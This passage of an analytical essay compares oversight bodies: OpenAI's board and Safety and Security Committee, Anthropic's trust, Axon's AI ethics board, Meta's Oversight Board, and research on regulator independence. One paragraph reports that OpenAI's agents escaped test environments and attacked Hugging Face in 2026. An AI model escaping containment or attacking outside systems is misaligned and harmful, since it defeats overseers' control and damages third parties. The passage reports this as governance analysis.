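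Jennings's questions give a mixed result. The board had never dismissed a chief executive before, so there were no precedents. Altman's June interview suggests that he did not believe the board was bound to keep him. Both expectations had a sensible reason behind them, because an AI developer whose researchers walk out can do little for humanity. Almost the whole staff criticised the directors and plainly thought the criticism was justified, which is what Hart looked for.

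An informal mandate still had not bound the directors before that Friday. A body bound by an informal mandate follows the expectation, and these directors apparently did not know how strong it was. The present board does know, and if it avoids confronting Altman because it remembers November 2023, it is bound by an informal mandate, as its predecessor was not. This is untested, because no such confrontation is on record since.

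### Whether a better process would have worked

A simpler explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly and would have succeeded if they had prepared their case. The outside review partly supports this. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and OpenAI reports that the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had rushed, without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond.

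According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed. He called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust". Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI published only a summary of the review and announced Altman's return to the board at the same time. The people who released the summary had an interest in closing the matter, but they conceded that the dismissal was lawful even though this did not help their side.

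The former directors agree about the haste but explain it differently. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events, and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said that the directors told almost nobody about their plan because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. If she is right, the secrecy was at least partly a response to Altman's power within the company. Sutskever's 2025 testimony favors the simpler explanation, that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

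The signatures on the letter are the best evidence against the simpler explanation. Sutskever testified that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, drawing largely on material from Murati. He and Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and both signed, so a lack of explanation cannot account for their signatures. They may not have changed their minds about Altman, but by Monday they were choosing between his return and an empty company. More openness would probably have won the directors some support and a few more days, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the share sale, and it would have given Altman time to organise.

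Toner and McCauley later concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. One episode is not enough to establish such a general claim, but it does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is of limited use if it cannot also keep the staff.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the leaders of a long-term safety team resigned. According to OpenAI (2024), Taylor chaired the committee, its other first members were Altman, D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and it would make recommendations to the full board. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted the criticism that a panel of insiders might provide little or no independent oversight.

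Altman left the committee that September. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI also said that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. In four months, the committee had moved from giving advice to holding something like a veto. OpenAI announced each step, so this was an open revision of the committee's remit, unlike the slow change that boards with only advisory power sometimes undergo.

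The remit was still easy to undo because it rested on a resolution that the same board could repeal. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and the Fletcher School notes that the $6.6 billion they provided in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, adding, "That will not change." Five months later, both states obtained more detailed promises, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

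### Which roles a court could now enforce

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that a contract between the nonprofit and the new company would give the committee an "effective approval right, consistent with current practice", over the company's actions on safety and security. The company had evidently already been treating the committee's approval as necessary. In an interview carried by The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter likewise said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

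| Role | Basis before October 2025 | Basis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the company's safety and security actions | Board resolution of September 2024 and current practice | Contract between the nonprofit and the company |
| Halting a release | Board resolution | Commitment to both states, which applies even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release |
| Putting the mission before investors | Operating agreement, for all decisions | Company's certificate of incorporation, for safety and security only |
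| Choosing the company's directors | The nonprofit's control of the company | Special class of shares, as long as the nonprofit holds them |
| Assisting a rival that is close to AGI | Promise in the Charter | Same promise, in a Charter that the company must publish |

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. This is a large change from 2023, when the board's authority depended on whether employees stayed at the company. But the attorney general and OpenAI are the only parties, so an employee or a member of the public could not ordinarily sue under it.

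The parties turned one practice into a duty, but they also agreed that no other understandings, "oral or otherwise", would bind them on the same subject. This clause is in some tension with the phrase "current practice", which the memorandum does not define. If the two sides disagreed about the approval right, a court would probably need evidence of what the committee did before October 2025, such as minutes and messages.

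The mission-first duty is more enforceable than before, but it now covers only "safety and security issues" instead of everything the company does. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase. Not For Private Gain, in its comparison of the old and new structures, also lists nonprofit governance of AGI, once developed, as something the restructuring gave up.

Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The November dismissal was at least an attempt to do so, but its outcome supports his conclusion. A court order would not have stopped 700 people from resigning. The new commitments should matter more for smaller decisions, such as delaying a launch, where nobody has a reason to resign.

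### What the committee did in 2026

Delayed launches also provide the best evidence of the committee's power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. But he testified the following May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

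OpenAI was defending its treatment of the nonprofit in that case, so Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective. But he was under oath, and the details are modest enough to be believable. The informal delays suggest that the company waits for the committee to finish even when the committee has not objected to anything. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

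Much less is known about the committee's part in the events of that summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee before then about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

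The decisions to slow down are also hard to trace to the committee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. The company restarted its largest training run ten days later. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models and then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns about that model to OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the public explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither Kolter nor OpenAI is known to have said whether the committee asked for either step.

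The committee may have been active despite this silence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". If the leaders had already decided to hold a model back, the committee had nothing to veto. However, OpenAI had promised the two states a power to require safeguards, and by early September 2026 it had not added that power to the framework, which dates from April 2025.

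Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed an open letter to the committee, among others, about monitoring advanced models and protecting internal debate. They seem to have regarded the committee as a place to appeal over the heads of management. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders replied publicly that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The committee is also to hear disputes with the outside evaluators whom OpenAI has admitted under its embedded-evaluator pledge.

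Part-time directors can do only some of this work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although OpenAI had agreed to provide the personnel the nonprofit reasonably needs. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has the legal power to stop a release. In early September, Kolter was still the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had promised to name a second by late October.

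### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divided the same powers differently. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023, have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. This power is written down, and the trustees have used it to elect directors including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. But Anthropic has disclosed little about how the trustees choose directors or what they expect of them, and no public dispute has shown what would happen if they elected someone whom management or investors opposed. Under a written procedure, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, whereas OpenAI's investors and staff had to use outside pressure to override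 its board.

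## Two company boards: Axon's ethics board and Meta's Oversight Board

Axon and Meta each set up an outside board to review the company's conduct, but neither board had the power over the chief executive that OpenAI's directors held. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, founded its AI ethics board in 2018 with a one-sentence purpose and a page of promises. Meta gave its Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, a charter, bylaws and a trust to hold its money. Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced a new weapon over their objections. When Meta announced sweeping policy changes in January 2025, its Oversight Board sharply criticised them but stayed in place.

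### What Axon promised in 2018

Axon (2018) announced its board on 26 April 2018, the day of the first meeting. The board's mission was to provide "expert guidance" on AI products, with particular attention to their impact on communities. It would meet twice a year, and Axon would publish one or two reports a year about its work. The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the members were there to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

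At the first meeting the board also established operating principles, worded as commitments from Axon. The first promised the board an opportunity to discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks while Axon was considering it. Axon would also discuss new products with the board "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns". The remaining principles mostly committed Axon to explaining how its algorithms worked, how people might misuse them, what data had trained them and how it kept data secure.

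The duty to consult was therefore written down from the start. But the principles set no minimum time for a review, did not require Axon to wait for an answer, and set no penalty for skipping the discussion. It was also unclear whether announcing a plan counted as launching a product.

The members had little formal independence. Axon picked the first members, and the principles gave them no fixed terms. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, though some declined the money or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that ran the board's agenda. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member. The members signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products in development but left them free to discuss anything Axon had made public.

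Some people Axon invited from civil rights groups refused to join, partly because of these agreements. On launch day, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP wrote to the new board, urging it to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances and to "hold Axon to its word".

### How early consultation became routine

In the first year, Axon kept its promises. The board's 2019 report called the company "fastidious" about the operating principles, but the board also complained that Axon's presentations took up so much of the early meetings that members had little time to deliberate. In one case, members learned about a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos, and the two sides scheduled meetings around the company's development timetable.

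The members concluded that they needed to be involved as early as possible, preferably before Axon began to design a product, because changes become expensive later. They asked the company to follow the principles by involving them in the earliest stages of "new or anticipated products". This request went somewhat further than the text of the principles because it set no threshold of ethical risk.

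Axon's handling of licence plate readers that October fits the same pattern. Twelve months before the first deployments, Axon announced that it would build the readers into its in-car cameras, and the board published its own report on them the same day. The company said it had incorporated the board's guidelines and would work with the members on a framework for police forces. By 2021, when Axon told the board about its plan for a drone-mounted Taser, both sides had reason to think that they would discuss such a product before Axon went ahead with it.

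### The face recognition report

In its best-known advice, also from the 2019 report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It said Axon should at least wait until the technology was far more accurate and performed equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. The members asked Axon to respond publicly and to commit to not developing face matching products, which identify a person by comparing a face with a database.

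Axon agreed, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, said face matching "raises serious ethical concerns" (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025). According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*, Axon's commitment applied "given the current state of the technology", so it could lapse if the technology improved.

This was a public concession on a valuable product line, but Axon may not have given up much at the time. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and the members noted that body camera batteries could not support continuous face scanning through an officer's shift. A less famous case is better evidence of the board's influence. In their resignation statement, the members recalled that Axon had withdrawn a new software tool it had already built for collecting data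 from social media.

### The vote on Taser drones

The board spent more than a year on the drone project, which Axon called ION. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how a subcommittee did the research and the full board then narrowed the question to one use, in which police would fly a Taser-equipped drone towards an armed person when going closer would endanger an officer. A Taser works only to about 25 feet, so officers in that position often use a gun.

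The members designed a pilot programme with the strictest safeguards they could think of. A human would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Nearly all the members wanted a local legislature to authorise the drones first. They then voted eight to four to recommend that Axon not run the pilot, even with all of this in place.

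The four in favour argued that police in the United States had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year and that the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority accepted that the drones might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would last beyond a pilot. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many officers dismissed by one agency find work at another, so Axon could vet an agency without knowing which officers would operate the drones.

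Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, the week before. Smith planned to install the drones in schools, where a remote operator would fly them using a network of cameras. The board had discussed schools only briefly, had designed no safeguards for them, and had warned Axon for years against persistent surveillance.

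Axon told the members about the plan shortly before going public, and they objected strongly. "I begged Rick not to go public", Friedman later said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the company had "bypassed Axon's commitment to consult" them and that they had lost faith in it as a responsible partner.

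Axon paused the project the same day. Smith had defended the announcement by saying the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). After the resignations, he called it "unfortunate" that some members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Smith's public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He also pointed out that Axon was years away from a working product, so it had no need to hurry.

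### Which expectation Axon broke

The wording alone gave Axon some defence, since it had launched no product and the board had been discussing armed drones for over a year. Its conduct is harder to defend under the promise about technology that it was still "considering". Drones in school ceilings were a new application with obvious ethical risks, and telling the members shortly before an announcement gave them little opportunity to discuss the pros and cons.

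Friedman and colleagues say the episode broke Axon's promise to consult the board before "making such announcements or decisions". The operating principles do not mention announcements. Over four years of practice, the promise to consult the board about products seems to have grown to include an unwritten expectation that Axon would also consult it before announcing a plan.

The rule that Axon should involve the board early does well on Jennings's questions. The licence plate readers were a precedent, and the board's request for early involvement in 2019 shows that its members believed in the rule three years before there was any dispute. There was also a good reason for the rule, since a chief executive who has promised the public a weapon finds it harder to take advice against building one. When Axon departed from the rule, three-quarters of the board left.

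The board members expected only that Axon would consult them. In their statement, they acknowledged that they were "advisory only" and had seen the company reject their advice before. They had also drawn up safeguards in case Axon ran the drone pilot against their recommendation. So they had not acquired a veto or claimed one, but they could not accept that Axon had gone ahead without hearing them out.

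The consequences for Axon faded fairly quickly. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that the company stop developing the drones, and Axon opposed the proposal at length. In April 2023 Axon again described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and soldiers. Axon said in its annual report for 2022–23 that it had not shipped a Taser drone to anyone. The main pressure in 2022 had come from the board's members and the press, neither of whom buys Axon's products. The members had always told Axon that its real customers were the communities being policed, but police agencies sign the contracts, and none is on record as having made the board's approval a condition of sale.

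### The council that replaced the board

Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. According to The Markup, the council advises on "a limited number of products per year", and an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 Axon's website had no reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon still called the new body independent, and used the same word in a November press release, *Connected for Safety* (2026).

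Smith now speaks well of early consultation. Police1's *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future* (2026) describes a talk in which he told police chiefs that the council's recommendations had not always been easy to hear. "We'd rather talk to them early", he said, so that Axon learns of concerns before a product reaches the market. Smith may have drawn that lesson from 2022, but only Axon and the council know how often they talk early. With the old board, outsiders could at least read Axon's promise and judge whether the company had kept it.

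The face recognition commitment also ended. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial in which Axon cameras worn by about 50 officers compared faces with watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, quotes Smith describing the trial as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said the technology had become significantly more accurate.

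Axon had tied its 2019 promise to the technology of the time, so better technology could justify a change of position. But the old board had also made equal performance across races a condition. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still "disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals", and that a person would review every match. Friedman, who had left the board three years earlier, said that Axon should publish its evaluations. He said the company had "found an agency willing to go ahead" and was simply proceeding.

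### Meta's charter, bylaws and trust

Meta, then called Facebook, tried to settle in writing much of what Axon had left open. In September 2019 it published the charter of its Oversight Board, which is the main governing document. The bylaws set out procedures. A trust holds the board's money and owns the company that employs its staff. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* describes the trust agreement as the structure that "safeguards the Board's independent judgment from Meta".

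The drafting was partly a response to critics. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that people the company consulted worried that it could remove members. The final charter gave that power to the trustees, who may remove a member for violating the code of conduct but not for a content decision. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the company would select a few initial members, who would help choose the others, and the board would then lead the selection of their successors.

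Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) says that the trust would have at least three individual trustees and one corporate trustee, and that Facebook was conducting the search for the individuals. The trustees appoint and remove board members and review the board's annual budget. Facebook therefore could not dismiss a board member itself, but it had a large say in choosing the trustees who could.

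| Question | Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Guiding and advising on AI policing products, without approving them | Deciding on important posts and advising on content policies |
| Who chooses members? | Axon chose the first; members suggested and ratified later ones | Facebook chose the first few; the board leads later choices, and trustees appoint |
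| Who can remove them? | No rule in the operating principles | Trustees, but never for a content decision |
| Where does the money come from? | Fees from Axon | Meta, through a trust |
| Must the company consult it first? | Yes, on technology with substantial ethical risks | No, but Meta may ask for a policy opinion |
| Must the company follow its answer? | No | Yes on individual posts, unless that would break the law; no on policy |

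Axon's text was shorter than Meta's but stricter about consultation. Axon had promised to bring risky ideas to its board, whereas Meta could choose whether to ask for advice on a policy change.

### Binding rulings and optional recommendations

When a user or Meta refers a dispute about a post, the board can order the company to restore the post or take it down. Facebook promised to carry out these decisions promptly and to apply them to identical posts where that was technically and operationally feasible. The rulings were also meant to be precedents that future panels would generally defer to.

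In the same decision, the board may recommend a change to the company's rules, which Meta can reject but must respond to. Lawfare's *General Documents*, an archived guide, describes an initial period of 30 days for Meta to explain how it had considered each recommendation and which ones it would move to implement. The duty to respond was therefore part of the arrangement early on, not something users or journalists later forced on Meta.

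In *Oversight Board Facts*, Meta claims to have implemented all of the board's decisions "and most of the recommendations as well", but it gives no number. In December 2025, the board said that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations.

The two counts agree, but both rely on Meta's disclosures about its internal systems, because outsiders can check a published rule much more easily than a change in how software ranks reports. A percentage also counts a request to clarify a definition the same as a request to rebuild an enforcement system. If Meta accepts the easy recommendations, it can have a high adoption rate and still refuse most of what would cost it money. The number is still far better than anything available for Axon, where nobody published a tally of accepted and rejected advice.

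### How the board's work grew

The board's work has expanded considerably since it began, and Meta generally put the larger changes in writing. According to the timeline in the Oversight Board's *How we do our work*, the board issued its first policy advisory opinion in February 2022, urging Meta to restrict the sharing of private home addresses. That October it became able to put warning screens on eligible posts, having previously been limited to leaving posts up or taking them down. In December it made 32 proposals about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. Changes to the charter and bylaws in February 2023 let it issue expedited and summary decisions.

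These are open revisions of the remit, so they are not evidence of mandate drift. The growth is harder to classify where the board used a ruling on one post to examine the moderation system that had removed it. One of its first decisions, in January 2021, concerned an Instagram post from Brazil about breast cancer symptoms, which automated software had removed for nudity. The company had already restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended that the company tell users when software had moderated their posts and let them appeal to a human.

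The board came to deal with AI-generated content in the same way. In February 2024 it let a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden stay up, because Meta's rule covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said, and this one had been edited without AI. But the board called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling most manipulated media instead of removing it. Meta announced a wider labelling policy that April.

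In both cases the board's binding decision covered only one post, and its recommendations about Meta's wider system were not binding. People have come to see the board as a general critic of Meta's rules and software, a role that its power over single posts supports only indirectly. The charter allows recommendations, so the board stayed within its remit. But the expectation that it will give an opinion on every major change to Meta's content rules, whether or not Meta asks, may have become an informal mandate.

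According to its June 2025 bylaws, the Oversight Board's purpose is to decide on important pieces of content and issue opinions on Meta's content policies (Oversight Board, 2025). This covers a post made with an AI image generator, but not Meta's decision to train or release the model that produced the image. To stop a release, the board would have to persuade Meta to widen the board's scope, or treat the release as a matter of content policy and hope that Meta accepted that interpretation.

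### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with a crowd-sourced system. It also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and said it would remove many kinds of rule-breaking posts only after users reported them. These were among the largest changes to Meta's content policies since the board began work.

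The Oversight Board's first reaction was friendly. Its statement noted criticism of the old fact-checking programme and welcomed the chance to learn more about the new approach from Meta over the following weeks. Meta had therefore probably not consulted the board in depth beforehand. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that critics asked what purpose the board still served, since Mark Zuckerberg had once justified it by saying that Facebook should not make so many content decisions alone.

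Meta's Oversight Board had four open cases about hate speech, and one of its members, Paolo Carozza, told Engadget that the board would use them to examine Meta's new rules. The board published a group of decisions in April. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and objects that Meta had released no information about any prior human rights assessment. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* describes this as a sharp rebuke that could bring the board into conflict with Zuckerberg.

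The Oversight Board objected to an irregular process and missing human rights work, citing Meta's public commitment to United Nations principles on business and human rights. Unlike Axon's board members, it could not point to a company promise to consult it. If the board believed that Meta had to ask for its opinion before a change of this size, it was relying on something outside the charter, and its complaint did not claim that Meta had such a duty.

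One of the April rulings shows both kinds of power. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* dealt with two anti-immigrant posts, one from a Polish political party that had used a racist term. A majority found that Meta should remove both posts, and Meta had to comply. The decision also repeated the board's concern about the January changes, but Meta could acknowledge that concern and leave the changes in place. The board noted that the new rules had not altered the outcome of the cases, so it did not have to decide what would happen if a ruling conflicted with the revised policy.

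Later that year Meta asked the board for a policy opinion on extending Community Notes, its crowd-sourced replacement for fact-checking, beyond the United States. Meta was still consulting the board, but about the next step of a decision it had already made without the board's advice. The charter did not require it to seek that advice first.

### What the charter protected

The charter gave Meta's board members a way to object and keep working, which Axon's members never had. Meta could not remove them for the April decisions, because only the trustees could remove members and the charter did not allow removal over content decisions. The board also had pending cases, its own staff and a right to publish. After Axon ignored its board, the members had to either stay on or resign. Resigning got them an immediate pause, but they could do it only once, and afterwards Axon was free to design a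 weaker body.

The Oversight Board's funding is only partly protected. Meta added $150 million to the board's trust in July 2022, and Reuters accurately describes the board as one that "operates independently but is funded by Meta". A trust can stop Meta's executives from taking back money the company has already paid, but it cannot make Meta pay more when that money runs down. The board's long-term size therefore depends on the company's goodwill, as its scope does.

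The board's influence over the general direction of Meta's policies also depended on the company's goodwill. Meta could choose whether to ask for an opinion, whether to follow a recommendation, and how much to explain. The detailed charter may even have made this discretion safer for the company, because it separates binding rulings from advice so clearly that Meta can ignore the advice without appearing to break a rule. Axon's promise was vaguer and easy to read as a broader commitment, so members of its ethics board could plausibly accuse the company of breaking it.

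### Whether the boards mainly lent legitimacy

Critics argue that such boards do more for a company's reputation than for the people its products affect. The civil rights coalition of 2018 warned that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred people from heavily policed communities. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to address the harms of their own products by setting up advisory boards was "a very problematic concept to me".

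Much in both companies' records supports this. Axon won praise in 2019 for giving up a product it was not building, and it returned to face recognition once the board that had opposed it was gone. It still cites an "independent" council whose advice the public has not been able to read. Meta can point to perfect compliance with the board's rulings, but those rulings cover very few of the posts it moderates, and it made its most important policy change in years without waiting for the board's view.

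The objection does not explain the boards' full record as well. Axon withdrew a finished tool for collecting social media data, and it paused the drones within days of announcing them. Its board published a detailed argument about weaponised drones, including safeguards that a legislature could copy. Meta says it has adopted most of its board's recommendations, all of which it could have refused. An advisory body created only for show would probably have achieved less.

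A board that lends a company legitimacy also gains influence over it, because the board can withdraw that legitimacy. The nine resignations hurt Axon because the members' reputations had given it credibility. A board that refused to lend any credibility would lack this leverage. But the leverage works best when a company is worried about its reputation, as Axon was in June 2022, a few days after a school shooting. By the time of the Edmonton trial, Axon had a new council, and Friedman could only criticise the company in the newspapers.

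Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop". He thought ethics boards had some use, but that a company can override them when enough money is at stake. In Edmonton, the police had to submit a privacy assessment to Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, whose office was still reviewing it when the cameras were already running. The review came late, but it was required whether or not Axon wanted advice.

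## What older public bodies show about practice turning into duty

Ryan Calo's view that ethics boards need law behind them depends on written protections changing how an overseer behaves. AI oversight bodies are too few and too new to test this, but regulators and central banks have decades of records, and researchers have compared their statutes with what happened in practice. There are also well-documented cases of advice, habits of consultation and vague doctrines becoming obligations. Most of these older bodies had powers that AI bodies lack, such as fining companies or setting interest rates, so their experience only partly applies.

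### Whether written independence produces actual independence

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, in which a researcher scores how far each case belongs to a category such as "independent in practice", then checks whether a condition is always present when the outcome occurs and whether the outcome always occurs when the condition is present.

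This research takes its formal independence scores from an index by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, who checked agencies' statutes for the length of the head's term, the rules on dismissal, the source of the budget and similar provisions. To measure independence in practice, Maggetti looked at how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency was in contact with either, and how much outsiders influenced its budget and regulation. He scored independence from politicians and from the regulated companies separately.

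In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) plotted actual independence from politicians against formal independence for 16 regulators. On their fitted line, a regulator's actual independence equals 0.32 plus 0.37 times its formal independence. But the slope's standard error, 0.43, is larger than the slope itself, and formal independence accounts for only 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. With only 16 cases, the data are consistent with the law having no effect or a substantial one.

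A larger study, Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), found a stronger role for formal independence. It covered 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. Hanretty and Koop could not observe daily interference in so many agencies, so they collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives and calculated two measures for each agency. Turnover is one divided by the average length of service in years. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of chief executive. They put both measures on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so a high score means that chief executives stay a long time and remain in office when governments change.

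The measure of formal independence included most of Gilardi's items but weighted them based on the data. Rules against the agency's head holding another public office had a large weight. The source of the agency's money had very little weight because it was only weakly correlated with the other protections, but it could still matter a lot to a particular agency.

Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with more formal independence were also more independent in practice, after allowing for differences between countries. The effect was modest: an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, a typical difference between agencies, raised actual independence by about 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. They calculated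 that for Greece's financial markets regulator to become as independent as Germany's BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator nearly the strongest statute in the sample.

The two results can be reconciled. A law can help on average even if some agencies do well without it and others do badly with it. The studies also measured different things, and a chief executive who serves a full term may still take a minister's calls every week.

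The favourable result is also somewhat fragile. Before controlling for other factors, the correlation between formal and actual independence in Hanretty and Koop's data is only 0.03. Countries where politicians tend to interfere may write stronger statutes because investors distrust them, which would hide the statutes' benefit in a simple comparison. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the finding depends on the researchers having controlled for the right factors. When they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of formal independence fell just short of the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance.

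### Choosing a friendly director

Governments that cannot give an agency orders can still choose who runs it. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examines party ties among about 700 people appointed to senior posts in more than 100 Western European regulators between 1996 and 2013. In the fifth of the sample with the least formal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the most. The pattern held after controlling for country, agency size and several other factors. Chief executives were much more likely to have such ties than other senior appointees.

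Appointing political allies complicates the evidence from chief executives' terms. A government that has placed an ally at the head of a regulator has no reason to remove that person, so the regulator will score well when independence is measured by turnover. Hanretty and Koop respond to this possibility by citing long-serving executives, such as the first head of Sweden's environmental agency, who successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. These examples are persuasive for the individuals involved but are weaker evidence about the many executives who served ordinary terms. Party membership alone, however, does not prove that an executive takes instructions from the party.

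The US testing centre lost two directors in 2026, so it would score very badly if independence were measured by director turnover. Both departures would count equally, although reports tie only the first to the White House. Britain's AI Security Institute looks more like a case that Hanretty and Koop describe, in which drafters in Commonwealth countries give ministers wide powers but expect them to use those powers rarely. The institute could be considerably more independent in practice than in law.

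Neither institute would have qualified for the sample, however, because it included only agencies outside the ordinary chain of command. The research therefore compares agencies with stronger and weaker statutory protection, and cannot show what would happen if Congress or Parliament gave protection to an institute that has none.

Its lesson about appointments applies more directly, including to private boards such as Meta's, whose first members the company helped choose. A company that expects to lose control of a board once the members are appointed has good reason to choose them carefully.

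Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators tended to become more independent of politicians as they aged, and that those most active in European networks of regulators were the most independent of industry. Colleagues abroad supplied expertise and could become allies in a dispute. Hanretty and Koop also tested the effect of age and found none, so AI institutes cannot count on time alone to make them independent. International links have not reliably helped them either. In September 2026, the American government asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

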